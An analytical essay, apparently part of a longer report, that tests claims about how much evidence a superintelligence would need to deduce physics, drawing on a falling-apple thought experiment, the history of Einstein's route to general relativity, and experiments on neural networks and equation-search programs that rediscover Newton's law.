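Suppose that the webcam records 30 frames a second and that someone lets go of the apple at the first frame. By the second frame it has fallen 5.45 millimetres, and by the third it has fallen another 16.35 millimetres. The difference between those two distances is 10.9 millimetres, or 1.09 centimetres. If *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are the apple's positions in the three frames and *t* is the time between frames, then

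acceleration = (*y*₃ − 2*y*₂ + *y*₁) / *t*²

and 1.09 centimetres divided by (1/30 of a second)² gives the familiar 9.8 metres per second per second.

If the picture is about a metre high and has 1,080 rows of pixels, each pixel covers nearly a millimetre. A well-written program can locate the edge of an apple to about a tenth of a pixel, so we can assume an error of 0.1 millimetres in each position. The three errors combine to about 0.24 millimetres, roughly 2 per cent of 10.9 millimetres, so the machine can measure the acceleration to about 2 per cent.

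But the machine can express the acceleration only in the units of the image, about 12 pixels per frame per frame. Converting this to metres and seconds requires a length in the scene and the time between frames. An apple 8 centimetres wide looks the same as one 8 metres wide that is a hundred times further away. If the machine can't distinguish between them, its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

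Three frames also give only one value for the acceleration, and a parabola can pass through any three positions, so the machine needs a fourth frame to check that the acceleration is constant. If the machine initially assigned equal probability to every value from zero to twice the true one, measuring the acceleration to 2 per cent would give it only between four and five bits of information. The three frames contain about 150 million bits, nearly all of them about other things, such as the colour of the apple's skin.

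Under Newton's law, any two masses attract each other with a force proportional to their product and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. An apple should therefore accelerate slightly less at the top of a room than at the bottom. General relativity changes Newton's predictions for an apple by a fraction of roughly *GM*/(*rc*²), where *G* is the constant in Newton's law, *M* and *r* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. The table compares these effects, and the attraction between two apples, with the 2 per cent error.

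| Effect | Size relative to the apple's acceleration | How many times smaller than the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity weakening over a metre of height | 3 parts in 10 million | 70,000 |
| Corrections from general relativity | 7 parts in 10 billion | 30 million |
| Attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart | 3 parts in a trillion | 8 billion |

A longer fall would improve the measurement, but not enough to show that gravity weakens with height. An apple takes 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, and with three evenly spaced frames from that fall, the same camera could measure the acceleration to about 0.05 per cent. The measurement would have to be about 1,600 times more precise to detect the weakening over that metre.

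We can also convert the gap into bits of evidence. Suppose we give the machine the Earth's exact mass and radius, so that the two theories predict slightly different accelerations. With a 2 per cent error, three frames would provide, on average, less than a million-billionth of a bit in favour of the right theory. Collecting one bit would take about 1.4 million billion separate drops, or more than four million years of continuous video.

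Without the Earth's mass and radius, even a perfect camera wouldn't help the machine tell general relativity from Newton's theory. It would have only one measured acceleration, which both theories could fit exactly with slightly different values for the Earth's mass. The likelihood ratio between the theories would be 1, so the frames wouldn't change the odds between them. The strong reading therefore fails, unless the frames contain some other clue or the machine already had a good reason to favour general relativity.

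### What the apple leaves open

In his essay, titotal grants that the machine could work out the image format and that the first picture would rule out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple rotates slightly between two frames, points near its centre move more than those near its edge, and parts of its surface disappear on one side as others appear on the opposite side. He thinks the machine could infer from this that the red patch is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame would allow it to consider acceleration.

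He warns, however, against extrapolating from this early progress. The frames are highly correlated, so once the machine has assigned a high probability to steady acceleration, frame 21 adds very little to the first 20. A better camera may not help either, since a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on records no more useful information than a Game Boy's camera. Yudkowsky's story also shows diminishing returns, as four of the seven grids add almost nothing.

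A further objection is that the machine can't isolate the force it needs to study. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other, so a machine that knew nothing about the Earth would seem to have evidence that masses don't attract. titotal calculates that two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would accelerate towards each other at 2 × 10⁻¹² metres per second per second. He appears to have given the force in newtons without dividing it by the mass of an apple. The correct figure is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, and the apples would take about 30 hours to meet in empty space, not the five days he gives. But the force is billions of times weaker than that of a gentle breeze on an apple, so the mistake doesn't affect his argument.

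He compares this with the experiment in which Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls. Cavendish needed a very heavy ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Nobody could collect the same data by accident, and a machine that can only watch can't remove the air from the room.

The machine must also weigh many rival explanations. The camera might be in a spaceship that is accelerating upwards, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything. Objects might have some unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground, or they might simply speed up when nothing holds them back. The accelerating spaceship is especially hard to rule out. If general relativity is right, nobody inside a small closed room can tell steady acceleration from uniform gravity, so watching an apple fall there can't exclude the spaceship, however good the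 camera is.

To explain the fall by Newton's law, the machine must assume an enormous mass outside the picture. The Earth has about 6 × 10²⁵ times the mass of a 100-gram apple, and its centre is more than 6,000 kilometres below the camera. titotal says that Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, counts heavily against this assumption. I think he overstates the problem. A very large number can have a very short description, as 10²⁵ does. And as one reader replied, a sensible machine would expect the world to continue beyond the edge of the picture. But a planet of that size is only one of many possible explanations, and three frames give the machine no reason to prefer it to the spaceship.

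The bent blade of grass doesn't help much. How far a blade sags depends on its weight and its stiffness, and a heavy, stiff blade can have the same shape as a light, floppy one. The machine could guess from the picture that something pulls the grass downwards, but it couldn't calculate how hard without knowing what grass is made of. A reader of titotal's essay makes a similar point about the apple, saying the machine couldn't tell from the frames whether it was as light as a helium balloon.

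At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that his two pictures are computer graphics. The apple comes from an animation and the grass from a modelling project, and the programs used to make them contain neither Newton's law nor general relativity. He says nobody could deduce general relativity from these pictures, and the machine can't rule out that its own frames are simulated too. The example shows that a convincing picture of an apple doesn't require the real laws of gravity. It is less persuasive as a general objection, because people have managed to do physics without being able to rule out a simulation either.

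He also mentions two astronomical tests of general relativity, the slow turning of Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the sun. He says Newton's theory leaves 38 arcseconds a century of Mercury's motion unexplained, though astronomers now put the figure at 43. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so either amount is far too small for a webcam to record from a falling apple.

### Other clues in the picture

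Several people replied that the apple's motion is the least informative part of the video. In the comments on *That Alien Message*, one reader lists what a machine might learn from a falling rock: the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the composition of the rock and the light source, how the camera was built, and that its makers see in three colours. He says the list took him five minutes, and a superintelligence could presumably do better.

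Some of these clues turn out to be undetectable when we calculate their size. By the third frame, a 100-gram apple is falling at about 0.65 metres per second, and air resistance is about 0.06 per cent of its weight. The effect would have to be more than thirty times larger for our webcam to detect it, though a longer fall would make it easier to see. Another commenter points out that the resolution may be too low to measure air resistance at all, and that recording in three colours destroys most of the information about the light's spectrum.

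The colours matter because light offers the most promising route to relativity. A machine might notice that glass or water bends red and blue light by different amounts, work out the laws of electricity and magnetism, discover from them that the speed of light is special, and so reach Einstein's theories. One reader suggested that the sun's spectrum could also lead it to quantum physics, since the pattern of light from a hot object puzzled physicists until they supposed that light comes in packets. But the camera reduces the spectrum at each point to three numbers, and infinitely many spectra would produce the same three. titotal replied that the machine wouldn't even know which wavelengths each number covered. The frames also give no sign that light takes time to travel, because it crosses a metre in about three billionths of a second, a ten-millionth of the gap between frames.

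Before using any of these clues, the machine has to discover that the digits are a picture. In one online discussion, a programmer described how it might do this for an uncompressed image. The digits nearly repeat every three bytes, which suggests three colours, and also after each row, which gives the picture's width. The machine could then test whether a simple arrangement of solid shapes and a light source would produce similar numbers. A sceptic replied that a person thinks of these steps because he already knows about pictures, and that compressed video is much harder to decode. I find the programmer more convincing about uncompressed images, because the row width is easy to test and solid geometry requires no physics. However, even after recognising a solid red ball, the machine would still be far from finding the law that governs its fall.

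A test with human readers shows how much easier the task is when someone wants to be understood. In 2016 the astronomer René Heller published about two million binary digits online as a pretend message from aliens and asked people to decode it. According to the answers on the Planetary Habitability Laboratory's website (PHL, 2016), the aliens were 2.45 metres tall, lived for 180 years and sent the message with devices 100 kilometres across. Readers could recover these figures because the message included information about lengths and times, which our three frames lack. Even so, they couldn't be certain whether the aliens lived on the fourth planet of a small star or on a moon of a giant planet. The picture fitted both, and the person who set the question didn't know which was right.

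### Could general relativity win on simplicity?

If the data leave the odds between two theories unchanged, the machine's preference depends on its prior. A reader of titotal's essay made the most interesting defence of Yudkowsky on these grounds. Newton's law and general relativity both predict almost the same pull between ordinary objects, so evidence for that pull supports them equally. People treat Newton's law as the default because they learn it first and find it easier. A mind that had studied curved spaces as thoroughly as we study flat ones might think general relativity at least as natural. Its central equation fits on one line:

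*R*μν − ½*Rg*μν + Λ*g*μν = κ*T*μν

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy in them.

titotal answered that Newton's law needs fewer symbols and that Einstein's equation becomes long and ugly when written out in full. The reader replied that Newton's law also looks shorter than it is, because it assumes flat space. That is a fair point, but nobody in the exchange counted the bits for either theory. If general relativity took 20 more bits to describe than Newton's theory, the prior odds against it would be about a million to one, and the machine would need 20 bits of evidence to bring them back to even. If the difference were 200 bits, it would need 200 bits of evidence.

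titotal also asked which theory a programmer would use to simulate an apple falling in a room, and said that he would use neither, because a constant downward force gives the same result. The reader objected that this confuses the easiest law to calculate with the simplest law to state. Physicists do accept theories that are short to write down and extremely hard to compute. But "everything here accelerates downwards at the same rate" is both easier to calculate and shorter to state than either theory of gravity, and it fits the three frames equally well. A machine that knew only the frames should rank it above both.

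The machine might go beyond Newton's mechanics if it were searching for one theory that also explains why apples exist. Another reader argued that a world governed only by Newton's mechanics couldn't contain apples and grass, because living things depend on chemistry, and chemistry depends on quantum physics. General relativity would then be a natural way to add gravity to the quantum theory of particles and forces. This argument infers more from the apple's existence than can be inferred from its fall. But the machine would have to work out most of modern physics before reaching general relativity, and it would need enough computing power to discover which simple laws can produce an apple. Nobody has come close to calculating an apple from the laws of particle physics, even though we know those laws.

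Several readers instead compared the amount of data with the length of the laws. One guessed that the laws of physics would fit in less than a kilobyte and noted that a few images contain megabytes, which seems like more than enough. However, the machine also needs to describe what connects the laws to the pixels, including the apple, the lamp, the camera and their positions. Another reader thought this description would be far longer than the laws, so an ideal reasoner might prefer more complicated laws if they made the description simpler. The images can also contain megabytes of detail about the apple's skin that don't help the machine choose between theories of gravity.

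titotal eventually agreed that someone who knew what Einstein knew could defend general relativity as the simpler theory, because it builds on what physicists had already learned about light. But a machine with only three pictures would lack that information. The reader who had argued for simplicity said he was deliberately not defending the three-frame claim, which might well be an overstatement.

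### What a place on the list is worth

The weak reading is still tenable, because a machine that had explored enough mathematics could have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame, and nothing in the frames would rule it out. Riemann's example makes this more plausible, since people developed the geometry without needing it for physics. But the frames contribute very little. The machine could have produced the same equation without them, and after seeing them it would still have the spaceship, the charged ground and many other hypotheses to consider alongside general relativity.

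General relativity also wouldn't be much use to the machine in that room. It makes practically the same predictions as Newton's law for anything the machine could drop, throw or balance there, so an engineer would build the same table using either theory.

Having a theory already on the list helps when better data arrive. Suppose the machine starts with odds of a million to one against general relativity compared with Newton's theory, which is about 20 bits. A measurement for which the two predictions differ by six times the likely error will provide, on average, about 26 bits of evidence for whichever theory is right. One good measurement could therefore overturn those odds. A scientist who had never thought of general relativity would see only that Newton's prediction had failed, and might spend years looking for a replacement.

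The machine could also use the theory to decide what to measure. It would request observations of planets close to the sun instead of wasting time on more apples. This is an advantage in generating hypotheses and choosing experiments, and titotal accepts a version of it. He says an AI with the same information as human physicists could definitely have found the laws of physics much faster. He denies only that it could have done so without the experiments.

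Yudkowsky's example is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence a superintelligence would need, because it removes the evidence that distinguishes the theories. A real machine would hardly ever have so little evidence, as titotal himself points out. It could read about every experiment physicists have published, and some of those results may already contain enough evidence for a theory nobody has thought of yet.

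## General relativity: Einstein's evidence, and machines set similar problems

By 1907, almost everything Einstein needed for general relativity was already in print, some of it for half a century, but nobody had put it together. He finished the theory in November 1915 without help from any new experiment. His work is the closest thing we have to a record of how much evidence the best human scientist needs, although historians describe a messier process than the one usually presented in arguments about superintelligence.

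### What Einstein had to work with

In 1907 Einstein was working at the patent office in Bern and writing a review of special relativity, the theory of space and time he had published two years earlier. Special relativity implies that no influence can travel faster than light, which contradicted Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly over any distance.

Einstein's way out began with the fact that all bodies fall equally fast, whatever their weight or material. The Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had tested this by hanging different materials from the two ends of a balance. The Earth's rotation throws each material outwards in proportion to its inertia, while gravity pulls it down in proportion to its weight, so any mismatch between the two would twist the balance. In 1890 he reported that the mismatch was less than one part in 20 million. If one theory requires exact equality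 and a rival allows any mismatch up to 100 per cent, that result is 20 million times more probable under the first, so a single experiment provides about 24 bits of evidence. But Newton's theory already assumes the equality, so the experiment gave Einstein no evidence against Newton's theory. It only gave him more reason to look for a theory in which the equality couldn't fail.

Einstein later recalled that he hadn't known about Eötvös's measurements at first but hadn't doubted the equality. In 1907 the equality led him to the thought that a man falling from a roof doesn't feel his own weight. Acceleration can mimic gravity, as in the spaceship that webcam footage couldn't rule out, so Einstein could work out how gravity affects light by imagining a room that accelerates upwards. The floor rises while a beam of light crosses the room, so the beam seems to curve towards the floor, and gravity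 must therefore bend light too.

Einstein also had the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit, which the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had reported in 1859. He already hoped to explain it in a letter of December 1907, according to *Subtle Is the Lord* (1982), a biography by Abraham Pais, a physicist who knew him.

The last ingredient was geometry. According to special relativity, a ruler laid along the rim of a spinning disc contracts, so the rim measures more than π times the diameter. If acceleration distorts geometry and gravity is equivalent to acceleration, gravity should distort it as well. The historian John Stachel has called this disc the missing link in the history of general relativity. By 1912 Einstein knew he needed a mathematics of curved space and time, but he didn't have one. Marcel Grossmann, a former classmate who had become a mathematician in Zurich, pointed him to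 Riemann's geometry and to the methods Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had since developed for calculating with it.

### Two years with the wrong theory

Einstein's notebook from the winter of 1912–13 contains an equation very close to the final one. John Norton, a historian and philosopher of physics, concluded from the notebook in *How Einstein Found His Field Equations* (1984) that Einstein rejected the equation because he was mistaken about the form it had to take when gravity is weak. In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a different theory, which is now usually called *Entwurf* ("outline"), after the first word of its German title. Einstein even devised an argument that the kind of theory he had originally wanted was impossible.

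That year he and his friend Michele Besso also worked out how far the new theory would turn Mercury's orbit. John Earman and Michel Janssen reconstruct the calculation in *Einstein's Explanation of the Motion of Mercury's Perihelion* (1993) and report that the theory gave 18 arcseconds a century. In 1915 Einstein used a figure of 45, give or take 5, for the unexplained motion. A rival theory by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, which also combined special relativity with equal fall, predicted that the orbit would turn the wrong way. If we treat the 5 arcseconds as an ordinary standard error, we can convert these misses into bits.

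| Theory | Extra motion of Mercury's orbit (arcseconds a century) | Bits in favour of general relativity over this theory |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0 | 58 |
| Nordström | −7 | 78 |
| Einstein and Grossmann, 1913 | 18 | 21 |
| General relativity, 1915 | 43 | – |

These bit counts are too high, because astronomers suspected that a cloud of dust near the sun was pulling on Mercury. If there was even one chance in a thousand that dust supplied exactly the missing amount, Mercury's orbit provided at most about 10 bits of evidence against any of these theories. Even so, Einstein had good evidence against his own theory in 1913 and kept it for another two years.

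Einstein also nearly got evidence from a solar eclipse. As American Scientist's *Judging Einstein* explains, he had predicted in 1911 that the sun would bend passing starlight by 0.85 arcseconds, and noted that astronomers could check this during a total eclipse. The finished theory gives twice that amount because it adds the effect of curved space. In August 1914 a German expedition went to the Crimea to measure the bending, but war broke out and Russia interned its leader. A good measurement that summer would have contradicted every prediction of the bending that Einstein had on record.

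Einstein gave up the 1913 theory in the autumn of 1915, after discovering that it didn't treat rotation as he had thought. In a letter to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that November, he listed the theory's wrong figure for Mercury among his reasons. He went back to the approach in his old notebook, found on 18 November that it gave 43 arcseconds for Mercury, and presented the final equations a week later.

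David Hilbert, the leading mathematician in Germany, was working on the same problem. He had heard Einstein lecture in Göttingen that summer and submitted his own paper five days before Einstein's last one. For decades many people believed that Hilbert had found the equations first. Leo Corry, Jürgen Renn and John Stachel, in *Belated Decision in the Hilbert-Einstein Priority Dispute* (1997), compared the published version with printer's proofs from December 1915 and found that the proofs didn't contain the equations in explicit form. Part of one sheet of the proofs is missing, so some historians still disagree. Either way, Hilbert started from Einstein's principles and got very close within about five months, so the last step was within reach of another first-rate mind once somebody had supplied the principles.

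### Could Einstein have known before the eclipse?

Astronomers measured the bending in 1919. In Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), a journalist asks Einstein what he would have done if the result had gone against him, and he replies, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct." Ilse Rosenthal-Schneider, a student of Einstein's, said that she had asked the question, just after he showed her a telegram reporting that the result supported him. Her account makes the remark less daring, but Yudkowsky's defence of it doesn't depend on the occasion.

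Yudkowsky argues that picking the right theory out of 100 million candidates takes about 27 bits of evidence, even if the theory arrives as a hunch, because a physical brain without enough evidence can't single out the right answer except by luck. So when Einstein first wrote down the correct equations, he must already have had enough evidence to find them. If general relativity takes 29.3 bits to find, Yudkowsky says, Einstein is unlikely to have stopped reading physics at 29.5. He probably had plenty to spare, and so had good reason to be nearly certain. A surplus of 20 bits would have meant odds of a million to one in favor of his theory. An eclipse result three standard errors away from his prediction, worth about 6.5 bits, would still have left him nearly certain.

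A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Einstein's Arrogance*, a later discussion of the essay, objected that the claim that Einstein had evidence to spare conflicts with a rule Yudkowsky defends, the conservation of expected evidence. Under this rule, nobody can expect evidence they haven't seen to favour a particular hypothesis. A surplus is still quite plausible in Einstein's case because he was slow to notice the theory. The clues were old by 1915, and he had looked at nearly the right equation three years earlier. The objection would be strong if he had noticed the theory as soon as his evidence sufficed, because his surplus would then have been no larger than the evidence from the last clue he read.

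The economist Robin Hanson made a better objection in the comments on *Einstein's Arrogance*. He argued that most theorists who believe they have the right theory are wrong, so Einstein may have been one of the lucky ones. Another commenter suggested that Einstein had trusted one branch of mathematics while dozens of equally confident physicists trusted others.

Luck can make up for missing bits of evidence. Perhaps half a dozen people were seriously trying to replace Newton's law in those years. If each tried four theories, the two dozen attempts could make up for a shortage of between four and five bits, a small part of the 27. But we are discussing Einstein only because he succeeded, so the allowance for luck should be larger. Choosing the luckiest of 10,000 theorists in all fields could account for about 13 bits. Einstein would still have needed a good deal of evidence to find the theory,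 but that much luck could easily use up the surplus that was supposed to justify his confidence.

### Learning from the other laws

Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Speed* (2008) argues that Einstein needed few observations because he was inferring the law of gravity from the other laws of physics, not from the motions of planets. Someone who knows several laws can learn what they have in common, such as that they conserve energy and don't refer to an absolute speed, and can then expect the next law to share these features. In Bayesian terms, the known laws gave Einstein a better prior for the unknown one.

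Later physics supports this. In lectures at Caltech in 1962–63, Richard Feynman reached Einstein's equations without starting from curved space, by asking what sort of particle could carry a force like gravity. In the early 1970s, the mathematician David Lovelock proved that, in four dimensions, Einstein's equations are the only ones for curved space and time that respect the conservation of energy and involve nothing beyond second derivatives. Two numbers remain undetermined: the strength of gravity and the cosmological constant, a term Einstein added in 1917. Anyone who accepted the right principles would therefore have needed almost no further evidence to find the equations.

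Yudkowsky goes further and says that Einstein completed years of armchair reasoning without a mistake that took more experiments to correct. This is true only in the narrow sense that no new experiment corrected him. Einstein did make a serious mistake, and an old observation helped him correct it. Yudkowsky also thinks, with the caveat "as far as I know", that Einstein used Mercury only to check the finished theory, but the letters of 1907 and 1915 suggest that he had Mercury in mind throughout.

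One of the armchair principles that helped Einstein reach the correct equations also turned out to be wrong. He thought it should be impossible to distinguish an accelerating room from a room at rest while the rest of the universe accelerates the other way. But in general relativity, rotation has detectable effects even in a universe with nothing else to rotate against.

One of Yudkowsky's readers asked what share of the scientists who tried Einstein's method were right. Yudkowsky admits that people remember the scientists who succeeded, but says Einstein's success can't be pure chance because he succeeded several times in a row. Einstein's later career is a fairer test of the method than the reader's examples, Marx and Freud. The method had worked when Einstein took his principles from well-tested physics. But from the 1920s until his death in 1955, he relied heavily on what seemed mathematically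 natural as he looked for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism, and none of his attempts worked.

### How much of his evidence did Einstein waste?

In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky says that Einstein probably had overwhelmingly more evidence than a perfect Bayesian would have needed, because brains use information inefficiently. This remark matters more for the dispute than anything about the eclipse. The strong form of the claim is that the best human scientist wasted almost all his data.

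The claim is trivially true if we count every number in every physics journal, but nearly all of those numbers were irrelevant to gravity. If we count only relevant evidence, it is much harder to find any that Einstein didn't need. He relied on special relativity, the fact that objects fall at the same rate whatever their mass, the success of Newton's theory where gravity is weak, and Mercury's orbit. An ideal reasoner might have managed without one or two of these, but it couldn't have saved dozens of experiments because Einstein didn't use that many.

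Between 1912 and 1915, Einstein already had the principles, the mathematics and the data, and Lovelock's result implies that the correct field equations were very nearly fixed. A mind that could work out the consequences of each candidate equation in an afternoon would have saved him three years.

An ideal reasoner might have had the whole theory of general relativity by 1870, 45 years before Einstein. By 1868, James Clerk Maxwell had published the equations of electromagnetism, from which a sufficiently good theorist could have derived special relativity. Le Verrier had described Mercury's motion, pendulum experiments had confirmed to about one part in 50,000 that bodies fall at the same rate, and Riemann's lecture on geometry had just appeared in print. In 1870 the English mathematician William Clifford proposed that matter might be nothing but curvature of space, though he had no equation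 for it.

Yudkowsky imagines an alternate Earth where physicists instead patch Newton's theory with one correction after another and see the simple equations only after they have flown atomic clocks in aeroplanes. That is plausible, and it suggests that scientists vary widely in how much evidence they need. But Einstein himself needed few observations about gravity, which weakens the claim that he wasted evidence. A better reasoner could have improved on him mostly by finding the principles and calculating their consequences faster.

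*Einstein's Speed* adds that the eclipse measurement was too imprecise to decide the question and favoured Einstein essentially by luck. *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* (Kennefick, 2009) disagrees, arguing that the astronomers who took and analysed the most important data had good reasons to count them as a victory for him. The result mattered more to other people than to Einstein. American Scientist notes that, at the time, Mercury's orbit supported the theory but nobody could confirm its prediction about the colour of sunlight, so the eclipse served as something like a tie-breaker.

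### A model that predicts orbits

Researchers can give a machine a problem similar to the one Einstein faced in 1907. Newton's law of gravity works well for this because a computer can generate unlimited data from it and we know what the machine should find. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict the motion of planets, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, also learns the law Newton later found to explain it.

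They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded every planet's position at intervals of either a week or six months. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet doesn't move.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned more than the shapes of orbits by training copies of it a little further on new tasks. If the model had organised what it learned around masses, positions and velocities, it should have learned simple functions of those quantities from a few examples. It failed to do so, giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

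They also gave it 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets of our solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did badly. Finally, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and ran a program that searches for a formula matching the predictions. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas. In one of them, the force depends on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and does not depend on distance.

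A control experiment showed that the task was feasible. Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and it predicted forces by copying them from the two most similar cases it had seen. The formula search recovered Newton's law from these predictions all five times.

The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same orbit because all bodies fall equally. The orbits alone might therefore not have given the model the information it needed. Vafa and colleagues dealt with this by including two examples from each test system in the training data, so that only the distance still varied. They also ran a version with two bodies of comparable mass, and the formula was still wrong.

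A more serious objection is that the model had no reason to learn about forces, because an ellipse is enough to predict an orbit and the training rewarded only prediction. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello, where models that almost always predicted legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Newton's law had to explain falling bodies, the Moon and the tides as well as the planets, just as Einstein's theory had to fit the rest of physics. Both men got much of their evidence from reconciling different subjects, which a machine that sees only orbits cannot do.

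### Supplying the missing assumption

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the model had to learn from scratch that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues examined the model's internal representation of a circular orbit, they found four fuzzy clouds.

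The bins are also coarse, each about two million kilometres wide. For a planet like the Earth, gravity changes the motion from one week to the next by about the same distance, so in three consecutive positions the rounding errors are nearly as large as the effect of the force.

Liu and colleagues changed the setup by giving the model exact coordinates, adding noise to past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up, and varying how many past positions the model could use. When it could use 100, it resembled Kepler, in that they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it could use only two, it resembled Newton, and they could read the force almost perfectly, but the ellipse less well.

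This is a neat result, but the designers supplied a large part of the answer. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A model that sees only two positions can do the subtraction easily, and then only has to learn the acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass. Liu and colleagues limited the model to two positions because they knew that Newton's law has this form. Someone who didn't know the law would probably have chosen the model that predicted best, which saw 100 positions. Picking one number out of 100 takes fewer than seven bits of information, but the prediction scores would not have provided them. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian version would do better in unfamiliar situations, which could have been a reason to prefer it.

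Their method also requires a person who knows what to look for, because they found the force inside the network by checking for it. The network never output an equation.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor. The models' training data certainly included Newton's law of gravity, and with that law, one example was enough to calculate all the missing numbers. So having later knowledge in the training data didn't help much. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

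### Programs that search for equations

The control experiment succeeded because a different kind of program, one that searches for formulas, did the last step. Researchers have been building such programs since the 1970s, when Pat Langley began work on BACON, which he later developed with Herbert Simon and others. Given the planets' distances from the sun and the lengths of their years, BACON multiplied and divided these quantities until it found a combination that was the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used such a program to recover laws of motion from recordings of swinging pendulums. AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, found all 100 equations in a set taken from Feynman's physics lectures, while the best earlier software had found 71.

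By 2023 such a program could work from real astronomical data. Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of motion in our solar system, and a formula search then extracted Newton's law of gravity from the network, along with good estimates of the masses. But as Vafa and colleagues point out, Lemos's team had built in Newton's laws of motion, which describe how forces affect motion, so the network had to learn only how the force depends on mass and distance.

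We can roughly estimate how much the designers of a formula search supply. The search that Vafa and colleagues used could combine ten symbols: addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponential, inverse, two masses, a distance and a constant. Newton's formula is eight symbols long. Ten symbols can be arranged in 10⁸ sequences of that length, the same as the 100 million candidates in Yudkowsky's example, so the program needs at most 27 bits to find the law. A computer that tested a million formulas a second would finish in under two minutes.

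Newton's problem was harder because nobody gave him the ten symbols. He had to work out that mass was a quantity worth defining, and that the fall of an apple and the motion of the Moon belonged in the same table of data. Programs like these show that machines can search a given list of hypotheses far faster than people can, but they provide little evidence about who could have written the list. Researchers who know the answer can also unintentionally reveal it by leaving out symbols that would only slow the search down.

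Einstein was in an intermediate position. Once Grossmann had shown him the mathematics of curvature, the equation he wanted could be written briefly in existing notation. But he had gone to Grossmann because he already suspected that gravity was a matter of geometry, and no one had given him that idea as a candidate to test.

### Language models that stop at a date

A language model trained only on old text might avoid the problem of the list, because it would know roughly what the scientists of the time knew and would have to choose its own concepts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed such a test. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as suggesting training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can produce general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as artificial general intelligence. Zaruko's *The Einstein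 Test* says he made the proposal in an interview in Bangalore on 17 February 2026.

Hassabis had made the same point before, in remarks quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*. He said a program can play Go better than any person, but asked whether it could have invented Go. He wanted a system capable of what this report calls hypothesis generation, one that comes up with its own conjectures instead of only proving other people's.

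The date makes the test easier than it sounds, because by the end of 1911 Einstein had published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration and had predicted that the sun bends starlight. A model trained on everything from before 1912 would be given that equivalence, his most important idea, and would have to repeat only what he later did with Grossmann's help. For the test to include finding that idea, the training text would have to stop before the end of 1907.

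Later knowledge can reach the model in other ways. Old books come with new prefaces and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Developers usually train a model further so that it answers questions instead of only continuing text, and the examples they use may come from modern writers or models. Asking for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity also reveals which problem is worth solving. Einstein had to decide that for himself, against the advice of Max Planck, who warned him that he wouldn't succeed.

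The judges also know the answer, so if a model produces a million theories and an expert picks out general relativity, the expert has supplied about 20 bits of the information needed to identify it. This is the objection about lucky draws again, and the remedy is to let the model submit only a few theories and state its confidence in each. Success under those rules would be very strong evidence that machines can generate hypotheses as well as the best human. Failure would be weak evidence, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory.

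Nobody appears to have published an attempt on exactly these terms. The closest is Talkie-1930, a language model that Alec Radford, David Duvenaud, Nick Levine and their team trained only on English texts published before 1931. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* reports that it has 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The team measured the probability the model assigned to later events, tested whether it could write computer programs, and compared it with a twin trained on modern text. They also had trouble keeping later knowledge out of the training data.

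Despite the title of that article, Talkie-1930 can't take the Einstein test. General relativity was famous by 1920, and any large collection of English books from the following decade explains it. A model trained only on English text up to 1911 would lack too much of the work Einstein built on, because he, Riemann and most of the other physicists and mathematicians he relied on wrote in German.

The model could attempt a different discovery, that of the positron. In 1928 the English physicist Paul Dirac published an equation for the electron that seemed to require particles with a positive charge. In 1930 he proposed that these were protons, and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer objected that atoms would then be destroyed almost at once. Dirac accepted the objection and in 1931 predicted a new particle, the positron, which Carl Anderson found the following year. The equation, the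 wrong answer and the reason it was wrong had all appeared in English before Talkie-1930's cut-off date. Dirac took about a year and a half to get from the wrong answer to the right one, which fits in one sentence.

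## How machines passed through the human range in board games and mathematics

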